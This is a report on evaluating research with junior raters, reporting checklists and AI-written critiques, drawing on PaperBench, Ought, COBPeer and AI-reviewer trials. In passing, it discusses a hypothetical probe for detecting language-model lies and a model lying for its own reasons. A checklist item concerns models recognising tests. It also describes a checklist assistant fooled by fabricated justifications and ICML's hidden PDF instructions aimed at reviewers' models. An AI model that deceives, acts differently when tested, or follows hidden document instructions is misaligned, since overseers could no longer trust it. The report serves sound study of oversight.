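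A rater can check whether a paper's code reproduces a number in the abstract without reading the introduction, but other questions need context that takes time to acquire. In a 2018 relay experiment, volunteer programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical problem before passing their notes and code to a stranger. One person could have solved such a problem in 20 to 90 minutes, but the relay teams solved only four of the 40 they started. One problem passed through 41 people without anybody fixing a one-line bug. Many of the other problems had only a few players, so the result is weak evidence about what a well-organised team could do.

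### An invented example: a deception detector

A hypothetical paper claims that a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, tells lies from honest answers with 96% accuracy. The researchers tested it on 1,000 answers, half of them lies that they had instructed the model to tell. The overall question is whether the paper gives developers a good reason to use the probe.

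| Question | What the rater does | Can a junior answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code reproduce the 96%? | Runs it on a clean machine | Yes |
| Did test answers leak into the training data? | Searches for duplicates and close paraphrases | Yes |
| How precise is the result? | Calculates the margin of error, here about 1.2 percentage points | Yes |
| Would a cruder method do as well? | Trains a classifier on the length and wording of the answers | Yes |
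| Does the probe react to lies or to the instruction to lie? | Tests it on truthful answers that the model gave despite the instruction | Yes, if somebody has thought to ask |
| How many alarms would be false in real use? | Combines the error rates with an estimate of how often the model lies | Yes, given the estimate |
| Are the labels right? | Reads 50 answers without their labels and marks the lies | Partly; a senior settles disputed cases |
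| Is the idea new? | Finds the closest earlier papers and compares them | Partly; a senior makes the comparison |
| Would the probe catch a more capable model that lies for its own reasons? | Argues from evidence about similar detectors | No |
| Would a working detector make AI safer? | Considers how developers would use it | No |

A junior can answer six of the ten questions, and some of the answers are informative. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's answers is a lie and the probe is 96% accurate on both lies and honest answers. Among 100,000 answers, it will flag 96 of the 100 lies and 3,996 honest answers, so only about 2% of the answers it flags will be lies. A student can do this calculation, but somebody who knows how the model behaves has to supply the estimate that one answer in 1,000 is a lie.

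### Combining the answers

Suppose nine of the junior's ten answers favour the paper, but for the tenth the junior finds that the probe also flags the model's truthful answers whenever the model had been told to lie. The probe has learned to detect the instruction, so the paper's main claim is false. The paper would still score 90% if the organiser averaged the ten answers with equal weights, but it would correctly fail if one unfavourable answer were enough to reject it.

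A rule that lets any failure sink a paper has its own problem, because small errors accumulate. If a tree has 20 checks and raters get each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 answers are right in only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of evaluations. If raters make these errors on a sound paper, it will fail nearly two times out of three.

If two juniors answered every question and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of questions. A senior who correctly settled their disagreements, about two per paper, would raise the chance of getting all 20 answers right to 95%. The gain would be smaller if the juniors had learned to make the same mistakes.

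Accurate answers are no help with a question that nobody asked. If 30% of fatal flaws fall outside the tree and raters catch 80% of the rest, they find

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

of fatal flaws. Perfect raters would find only 70%. Extending the tree to cover 85% of fatal flaws would raise the figure to 68% without any improvement in the raters, so an organiser may gain more from a better list of questions than from better juniors.

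### Rubric trees in PaperBench

Good lists take a lot of expert time to write. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a tree of requirements, dividing each requirement until an expert who knew the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. Their team then reviewed the tree, and one of the paper's authors helped to correct it. The whole process took several weeks per paper.

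The 20 trees contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, an average of 416 per paper. One item is whether the code sorts rewards into 32 bins, as the paper describes. The score for a larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores beneath it, and the engineers set the weights by importance. Averaging suits replication because an agent that replicates half a paper deserves partial credit. It is less suited to deciding whether to believe a paper, as the deception detector shows.

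The trees made each decision easier, but there were so many decisions that experts still needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Starace and colleagues therefore had an AI model, o3-mini, do the grading and compared its answers with human grades on five papers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of real passes that the judge finds. Random grading scored about 0.49 and o3-mini scored 0.83. The model was best at judging whether the results matched the paper (0.94) and worst at judging whether the code looked correct (0.72).

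That pattern is a reason to have juniors run code instead of just reading it. However, the comparison treats the human grades as correct, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree on an item. That agreement rate would be more useful to an organiser deciding whether small questions make junior raters interchangeable.

*PaperBench* also has an advantage over evaluations of new research, because its engineers could read a finished paper and list what a replication must contain. An agent could therefore score 100% by faithfully replicating a paper whose conclusion was wrong. Someone evaluating a new deception detector has no finished answer to turn into a list, and has to work out what could be wrong with the detector.

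### Judges who see only one step

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who see only a fragment of an argument can judge it. Its experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. For each claim, one expert built a tree of supporting subclaims and quotations, and a second added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of a tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and one weak step was enough to reject the claim.

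With no evidence, judges did about as well as chance. With a full tree, their combined ratings classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. Together, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only ten of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rule for combining the ratings after seeing the data, and other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%. Trees with subclaims were not clearly better than a claim with a few quotations, which gave 65% accuracy. The experiment shows that people can detect some bad arguments one step at a time, but it offers little evidence that dividing an argument further helps.

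Under one rule, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film as art. The expert rebutting the claim could only use quotations, and no quotation showed that something was missing. A junior who checks one part of an alignment paper could easily make the same mistake, because the parts can each look sound even when the link between them is missing.

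Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, measured each stage of a simpler task. They gave 40 online workers questions that required several facts, such as where the 40th president of the United States was born, along with paragraphs containing those facts.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer the whole question directly | 80% |
| Divide it into simple questions | 78% |
| Answer one simple question | 84% |
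| Combine the correct simple answers | 97% |
| Recognise whether a question needs dividing | 68% |

Splitting may not have helped these workers at all. If a question has two parts and errors are independent, the chance of dividing it correctly, answering both parts and combining the answers is

0.782 × 0.841² × 0.973 ≈ 54%,

compared with 80% for answering it directly. This is probably too pessimistic, because a common error in dividing questions was to leave out an obvious final comparison, which a person could easily supply later. Even if somebody else divides the question perfectly, the chance is only about 69%. Splitting is therefore worthwhile when the whole question is beyond the rater, but not when a rater could have answered it anyway.

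The 68% is also worrying, because guessing would give about 50%, and Su and colleagues had just used four tasks to show these people what simple and complex questions look like. A junior may similarly treat "is the baseline fair?" as one question when it contains several. Combining the answers was easy in this study only because the correct simple answers settled the whole question, whereas ten correct answers about a deception detector don't settle whether it is useful.

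### Completed engineering and two rejected papers

A research project can pass many small checks and still fail as research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights, and the other was about raising an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

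The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The paper's one positive proposal was either the same as an earlier method or a fraction of another one. The proposal did worse on real data than on synthetic data, and the paper described it in two incompatible ways.

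David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked its five personality traits by hand and trained on small sets of text with little justification. The agent had also trained the model on text likely to contain words typical of each trait, then measured the trait by counting those words. The paper's main result was that changing the weights was no better than an existing approach, so Africa could not see what problem it solved.

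Juniors could have found several of these faults. Comparing two descriptions of a method takes patience more than experience, and a student who has taken a logic course could object when a paper concludes from a few failures that something is impossible. Recognising an earlier method under a new description is harder, and so is seeing that a careful result solves no problem. Nguyen had worked on the same question and already knew that the signals failed.

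AI reviewers also noticed many of the faults. The agents sent drafts to a reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It objected that the traits were "hand-picked" and that six failed statistics did not prove the general claim. But it listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to try a different approach.

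The reviewers' own scores show that the overall result depends heavily on how the parts are combined. Nguyen gave the alarm paper 1 for quality and 2 each for clarity, significance and originality, on scales from 1 to 4. The average is 1.75, a quarter of the way up the scale, yet Nguyen's overall score was the lowest possible. An organiser who averaged the four scores would have missed how badly the faulty reasoning damaged the paper.

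The study covers two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written both. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Africa complained in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the paper Africa had worked on. A second run on the alarm question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults. Because every draft was poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The reviewers' reasons are specific enough to be persuasive about these two papers, but they are weak evidence of how often well-executed research fails for such reasons.

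### Whether splitting only moves the hard judgement

The main objection to decomposition is that writing the tree and combining the answers still require senior judgement, which may be harder to notice there. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train other people to write trees of the quality they wanted. Ought wrongly rejected some true claims, most of them partly because the experts who wrote the claims and trees had made mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing decomposition methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same doubtful assumption.

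One reply is that an organiser can reuse a tree, since most of the questions about the invented deception detector would apply to any other detector. If the tree takes 40 hours of senior time to build and cuts the time a senior spends on each paper from 60 minutes to 15, it saves time overall once it has been used on 54 papers. That many papers is plausible for a laboratory whose AI systems produce many similar experiments, but not for one that receives a few unusual proposals a month. Reuse also works best for familiar flaws. A new type of detector may fail in a way that the old tree doesn't cover, and raters busy with the tree's questions may be less likely to notice.

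A tree also makes a senior's judgement easier to challenge. When a professor gives a paper 2 out of 6, colleagues may not know which fault mattered most. If the professor has to say in advance which failures would sink a paper, colleagues can dispute that choice before anyone applies it. The choice may still be wrong, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other trees for the same papers could have been just as valid.

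AI systems might write the trees. In *Researchy Questions* (2024), language models answered complex questions by dividing them into parts, answering each part separately and combining the results. This method scored highest on questions that needed long answers, but another AI system did the scoring, so the scores may reflect how thorough the answers looked more than whether they were correct. The models that Starace and colleagues tried in 2025 could not write reliable trees without help. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but a senior expert would still have to check whether a tree with hundreds of items had left out something important.

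Juniors can also review whole papers, as the students whom Stelmakh and colleagues selected and mentored did. An organiser could have one junior read the entire paper without seeing the tree and name its most serious problem. If that reader found 40% of fatal flaws, independently of what the rest of the group found, the share found by the whole group would rise from 56% to about 74%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a junior would likely also miss the flaws that a senior did not think to put in the tree.

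## Giving junior raters checklists and reporting guidelines

An organiser who wants juniors to answer small questions can sometimes use an existing checklist instead of writing one. Medical journals have used standard checklists since the 1990s, and several experiments have tested whether they help reviewers. Juniors whose only task was to work through a short checklist found most of the gaps in reports of clinical trials, but emailing a similar checklist to ordinary reviewers had almost no effect.

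### How a reporting guideline works

A reporting guideline is a minimum list of what a paper should report. The best known, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first appeared in 1996 and covers randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, whose 30 items include how the researchers chose the number of participants and what harms occurred in each group.

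Judging whether a trial's randomisation was sound takes some expertise. In *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020) replaced this open question with narrower ones that a student can answer by searching the text. One is whether the paper makes clear what stopped the person enrolling patients from knowing the next assignment. This matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo might hold back somebody who is very ill. The reviewer also checks whether the paper states the primary outcome (the main result the researchers set out to measure), how and when they measured it, and how they analysed it.

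A "yes" on a CONSORT item means only that the paper reports the information. A trial in which doctors could see every assignment in advance would get a "yes" if the paper described that arrangement. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not meant to assess quality.

### The COBPeer study

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested an online checklist called COBPeer in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial and gave each of them one of 119 manuscripts that 24 medical journals had gone on to publish. Of these researchers, 89% were physicians and about two thirds had some training in appraising trial reports, so they were not complete beginners.

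The checklist covered eight domains from CONSORT and a ninth on whether the researchers had switched their primary outcome after registering the trial. Each CONSORT domain had several bullet points, and one missing detail made the whole domain incomplete. The juniors first completed an online course with practice extracts and feedback. They then had up to 30 minutes for the manuscript, although nobody timed them.

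Chauvin and colleagues compared the juniors' answers with the reports that the journals' reviewers had written. They checked both against the judgement of experienced systematic reviewers, who specialise in finding and combining all the studies on a question. Two systematic reviewers assessed each manuscript separately and then settled their differences.

| | Juniors with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
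|---|---|---|
| Domains classified correctly, out of nine | 6.39 | 5.03 |
| Sensitivity to incomplete reporting | 86% | 20% |
| Specificity for incomplete reporting | 61% | 77% |
| Sensitivity to a switched outcome | 61% | 11% |
| Specificity for a switched outcome | 77% | 98% |

The juniors found far more gaps but also raised more false alarms. Suppose that half of all domains are incompletely reported. The chance that a junior's flag is right is then

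(0.5 × 0.86) ÷ (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.39) ≈ 69%.

The same calculation gives 47% for a flag from usual review, which is no better than flagging domains at random. Only 39% of the domains in the real manuscripts had a problem, so flags were right less often. Juniors' flags were right 59% of the time and those from usual review 38%. The average manuscript had 3.5 problems, and the junior flagged five domains, two of them wrongly. The junior missed about half a problem per manuscript, while the usual reviewers missed nearly three.

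The score out of nine is less informative than it looks, because most domains were fine and a rater who flagged nothing would have classified 5.46 domains correctly. That is higher than the score for usual peer review and less than one domain below the juniors' score. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful because they separate missed gaps from false alarms, and an organiser may care much more about missed gaps.

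The juniors were also much better at some domains than others. They found 89% of the manuscripts with inadequate trial registration details and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest. For harms, they flagged almost everything, including 44 of the 48 manuscripts that had reported harms adequately, so their flags were almost useless for identifying which papers had a problem. They flagged so many partly because one missing bullet point was enough for them, while the systematic reviewers counted a gap only if it would be a real barrier to using the trial in their work.

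In training, juniors assessed trial registration correctly every time, but got only 41% of the practice extracts on harms and 32% of those on participant flow (how many patients joined, dropped out and entered the analysis) completely right. They later raised many false alarms in both of these domains, so the practice results partly predicted where they would have trouble. An organiser could use practice results like these to find items that need rewording before anyone relies on the answers.

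### Why the comparison flatters the juniors

The juniors had a single task and a tool that listed almost exactly what the systematic reviewers would look for, whereas the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper and nobody had specifically asked them about these nine domains. A reviewer who noticed a missing detail but thought it trivial had no reason to mention it, and the study counted that as a miss. The 20% therefore measures how often reviewers mention these gaps unprompted, not how many they could find if they looked.

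The design favoured the usual reviewers in one way, because each manuscript had 2.5 of them on average and a comment from any one was enough for a flag. But Chauvin and colleagues did not test seniors who used COBPeer or juniors who worked without it, so the study can't show that juniors are better at this than seniors, or whether the juniors' results came from the checklist, the course or having only one job to do.

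It does show that juniors can do useful work that experienced reviewers mostly leave undone. Chauvin and colleagues propose that juniors check the reporting first and seniors then review the improved manuscript, but they had not yet tested this.

### Emailing the list to ordinary reviewers

A cheaper idea is to send the list to a journal's existing reviewers. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of this. For half of the manuscripts, reviewers got an extra email asking them to check ten important items that authors often report badly.

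Among 243 published reports of trial results, articles adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items if their reviewers had received the email and 66.6% if they had not (95% confidence interval for the difference −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points). Among 178 published trial protocols (plans for trials), the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

An earlier trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* had a similar result. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) scored 115 papers before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180. Suggesting a checklist to the reviewers raised the final paper's score by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding a statistician to the reviewers raised it by 5.5 points.

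Speich and colleagues suspect that unpaid, busy reviewers were unwilling to take on another task. Some may not have noticed the separate email. Others may have asked for the missing details, but authors ignored their requests. This possibility makes the results hard to compare with COBPeer's, because Chauvin and colleagues counted the gaps that juniors noticed, while the reminder trials counted the gaps that remained in the published papers.

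In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), one PhD student checked eight CONSORT items in 12 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* and wrote specific requests to the authors, with examples of good reporting. The editor sent these requests along with the ordinary reviews. Another 12 manuscripts received only ordinary reviews. After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported about 1.4 more of the eight items than the others, adjusted for starting quality (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6).

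So a junior's checks can improve the paper itself, at least when the junior is responsible for every item and the editor passes on the requests. The trial was small, and the student had already spent two years studying how to improve the use of such guidelines. The checks were also slow, averaging 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, a laboratory checking 1,000 papers would have to pay a junior for 1,450 hours, or most of a working year.

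### The NeurIPS checklist

Machine-learning conferences usually have authors fill in the checklist themselves. The 2024 NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions on topics such as limitations, error bars, computing resources and access to code. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The conference rejects papers without a checklist before review, according to the instructions in the appendix of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and a "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

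For a junior rater, these answers are mainly a guide to where to look. Some are easy to verify, such as whether the paper describes the hardware. Others look like simple yes-or-no items but are hard to check. Confirming that every theoretical result has a "complete (and correct) proof", for example, may take an expert several days. When a graduate student labelled checklist answers for *ReviewerGPT* (2023), an early test of AI reviewing, the student deferred to the paper's authors wherever the details were unfamiliar, which in a real review would leave those answers unchecked.

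Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 assistant in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, authors could submit a paper and its checklist to the assistant, which compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Only the submitting authors saw the results. Of the 63 who completed a survey afterwards, 70% found the assistant useful.

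That measures satisfaction. The assistant would have been a poor screening tool because it marked at least eight of the 15 answers as needing improvement in all 234 submissions. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracies and 14 reported that it was too strict. In one case it treated a thought experiment as a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

The assistant was also easy to fool. Goldberg and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some new justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned or included a made-up link to the code, and the assistant gave them full marks. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4, but any checker that can't open links will have trouble spotting a false one, which a junior rater could check in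 a few seconds.

### AI checks of trial reports

AI systems can apply CONSORT to far more trials than any group of juniors could. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 trials. When people reviewed 2,210 of its decisions, they judged 81% correct and another 10% partly correct. A common mistake was to count an event, such as a change to the trial's methods, as unreported when it had never happened.

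Different models can also apply different standards. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) had three models score the same 20 trials. The average score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models almost always agreed on whether a paper explained its background, and disagreed most about whether it reported why the trial had ended or stopped. No human experts scored these trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

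All of these models are weaker than the best current ones, so their error rates are probably out of date. But the problem with items about events that may not have happened comes partly from their wording, which could confuse a junior rater too. It is better to ask first whether the researchers changed their plan, and only then whether they explained the change.

### What a completed checklist can hide

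A paper could pass every item on a reporting checklist without addressing a problem that matters. For example, researchers training a language model to stop lying about the colours of fruit could publish their code and data, repeat the training ten times, report error bars and discuss the limitations, even if the model had never lied about fruit in a way that mattered to anyone. A junior who has ticked every box may also feel more confident in the paper than the checks justify.

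Authors can also satisfy a checklist without improving the research. After using the NeurIPS assistant, 14 authors told Goldberg and colleagues that they would write better justifications on the checklist, and six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. When authors resubmitted a paper with a new justification, they more than doubled its length over half the time. Most of the added text was probably honest clarification, but it shows how easily authors can put effort into the checklist rather than the research.

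A more serious risk is that researchers choose projects that are easy to document. An experiment with a standard benchmark and a fixed test set will satisfy most checklists more easily than an exploratory study of a strange behaviour that appeared once in a deployed model. If a laboratory funded whatever scored highest, it would get more benchmark experiments, even if exploratory studies were more important for safety.

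### A sketch of an alignment checklist

Alignment research has no reporting guideline that has been tested as thoroughly as CONSORT. The items below adapt the medical and machine-learning lists to experiments on AI models, and nobody has tested these adapted items. The second column lists questions that remain open after a junior rater answers "yes" to an item.

| Does the paper state … | What remains open |
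|---|---|
| the exact model, its version and the instructions it received? | Whether other models would behave the same way |
| how it defines the behaviour, and who or what scored it? | Whether the definition captures the behaviour that matters |
| how many prompts and training runs the researchers tried, and how they chose which to report? | Whether that choice favoured the result |
| any change from the planned main measure, with a reason? | Whether the plan was a good one |
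| whether the model showed signs of recognising the test? | Whether it would behave differently in real use |
| what the method made worse, such as general ability? | Whether the benefit is worth the cost |
| what would have to be true for the result to apply to more capable systems? | Whether it is true |
| which parts an AI system carried out, and where to find the full record? | Whether the AI system did them correctly |

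The item about the planned measure corresponds to COBPeer's check for switched outcomes. Raters can use it only if they can see the original plan, so a laboratory should save a dated copy before each experiment begins. COBPeer's juniors missed about four in ten switches even though they could consult a public register, so a second person should check this item when a decision depends on it.

For every "yes", the rater should copy the sentence that supports it, which makes the answer quick to check and hard to give without reading the paper. The form also needs a "does not apply" option. To limit false alarms, a "no" should count only if the missing information would prevent another researcher from judging or repeating the main result. COBPeer's systematic reviewers used a similar standard.

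Before using the checklist, the organiser could have several juniors and a senior apply it to the same ten papers. If the juniors flag an item on nearly every paper and the senior flags it on only two or three, the item probably needs rewording.

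## Giving raters critiques written by AI

An AI system can read a paper and write the rater a critique that raises problems specific to that paper, which a checklist can't do because its questions are the same for every paper. The best AI critiques now compare well with those of experienced reviewers. It is less clear that a junior who reads one will judge the paper better. The large trials at conferences tested other kinds of help, and on many tasks people who work with an AI system do worse than the system alone.

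### How good the critiques are

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also open each paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one was significant, and whether it came with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

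| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant, but the other two models' leads are not. The comparison probably favors the models, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers averaged almost nine, so they could include more minor points, which lower the combined score. It was also hard to judge how significant a criticism was. When two scientists rated the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed only 60% of the time.

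For a junior, who may act on anything in the list, plain correctness matters more. If each of five criticisms has an 86.2% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all five are correct is

0.862⁵ ≈ 48%.

A junior who believed everything GPT-5.2 wrote would therefore accept at least one false or unclear objection to about half of all papers. Current models are stronger, so this rate is probably out of date, but a model that makes fewer mistakes may also find fewer problems. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same ratings, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good, but they covered only 27% of the good points human reviewers had made. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 71% and 39%. A junior who can't tell good criticisms from bad ones may be better off with GPT-5.4.

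The scientists' comments described 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, in 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. A scientist who knew the field replied that researchers at CERN keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 more were about claims that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that an air-quality study ignored a known bias, although the study described a calibration procedure that corrected it.

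A careful junior can catch the last kind of mistake by searching the paper. The models' ignorance of norms is harder to catch, because the junior may not know the norms either. The models were best at checking statistics and reading code, and one scientist admitted to rarely reading code because it takes too long. AI critiques may therefore be more useful to a senior who knows the norms but lacks time than to a junior who has time but doesn't know the norms, though nobody has tested this directly.

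More AI critics would add less than an organiser might hope, because AI models repeat each other more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI models and 3% of pairs from two humans. Three models together commented on 83% of what human reviewers criticised, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. One AI critique is a useful addition to human reviews, since about a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing a human had written, and 82% of those were correct. But a junior who sees three AI critiques agree should not treat them as three independent opinions.

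### Reviewers' reactions at AAAI-26

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review a clearly labelled AI review. Each review cost less than $1 and contained no score or recommendation. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

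Of the committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

That share may be small because the human reviewers had already noticed the important problems, or because they ignored good advice. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to show how the same reviewers would have judged without one. The survey also can't show whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so.

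### Randomised trials at ICLR and ICML

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to receive AI feedback. The AI system commented on the review, not on the paper's merits. It asked reviewers to make vague remarks specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and objected to unprofessional language. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms.

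Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback probably prompted about 17% of recipients to make changes. Those who updated added an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This is good evidence that AI feedback can make some reviews clearer, but it doesn't show that reviewers found more flaws or reached better verdicts.

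Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied two policies on AI use at ICML 2026. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing. But it did not let reviewers ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for points to raise or for a draft review, so the experiment does not test AI critiques.

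The organisers took papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 out of 6 under the conservative policy and 3.32 under the permissive one. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. When reviewers from both groups judged the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. The permissive policy produced slightly longer reviews.

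In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Among the latter group, 15% had asked a model to identify strengths or weaknesses.

Non-compliance makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of any effect. According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy used a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If that gap also held for the reviewers in the experiment, the average effect of using a model would be the observed difference in scores divided by 0.69. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so the effect of use would be at most about 0.1 points in either direction. A text detector classed 48% of reviews under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy as human-written. This suggests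 a smaller gap in use, so a larger effect remains possible. Models could also have raised some scores and lowered others without changing the average.

Of the reviewers who used a model, 76% said it had improved their reviews. But area chairs gave the two groups' reviews of the same papers almost identical grades. The survey and the experiment covered different people, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. The contrast is still a reason not to rely on surveys such as AAAI's to show that AI help works.

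To enforce its ban, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs that told a language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted breaking it. A laboratory that wants to know how its raters use AI should therefore give them a tool that records their use instead of relying on a ban.

Neither trial shows whether juniors benefit more than seniors. Thakkar and colleagues stored no identifying information about reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues compared career stages only in the survey, where 37% of respondents were PhD students and 33% were faculty. Reviewers at different stages reported broadly similar experiences, but nobody measured whether their judgements had improved.

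### The junior, the AI and the two together

To learn whether AI critiques make juniors useful substitutes for senior experts, a laboratory has to compare a junior alone, the AI alone, and the junior with the AI, all on the same papers. Without a test of the AI alone, the results can be misleading. Suppose the junior finds 50% of serious flaws, the AI finds 80%, and the junior with the AI finds 70%. The critiques helped the junior, but the laboratory would find more flaws by using the AI's list alone.

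This pattern is common in other kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of many experiments, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of people or AI did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the review automatically as new experiments appear. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 cases that also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

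If performance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time, but would beat the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better, only about 40% of the time. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because which of the two does better alone in each experiment is partly due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

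*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared the AI model GPT-4.1 with non-expert human graders who used the same rubrics. Three administrative assistants graded school pupils' essays, and three research assistants with little biology training graded answers to technical biology questions. On the essays, the human graders differed from the experts' scores by an average of 16% of the scale, and GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points smaller. On the biology answers, the human graders' error was 14%, and GPT-4.1's was 1.5 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

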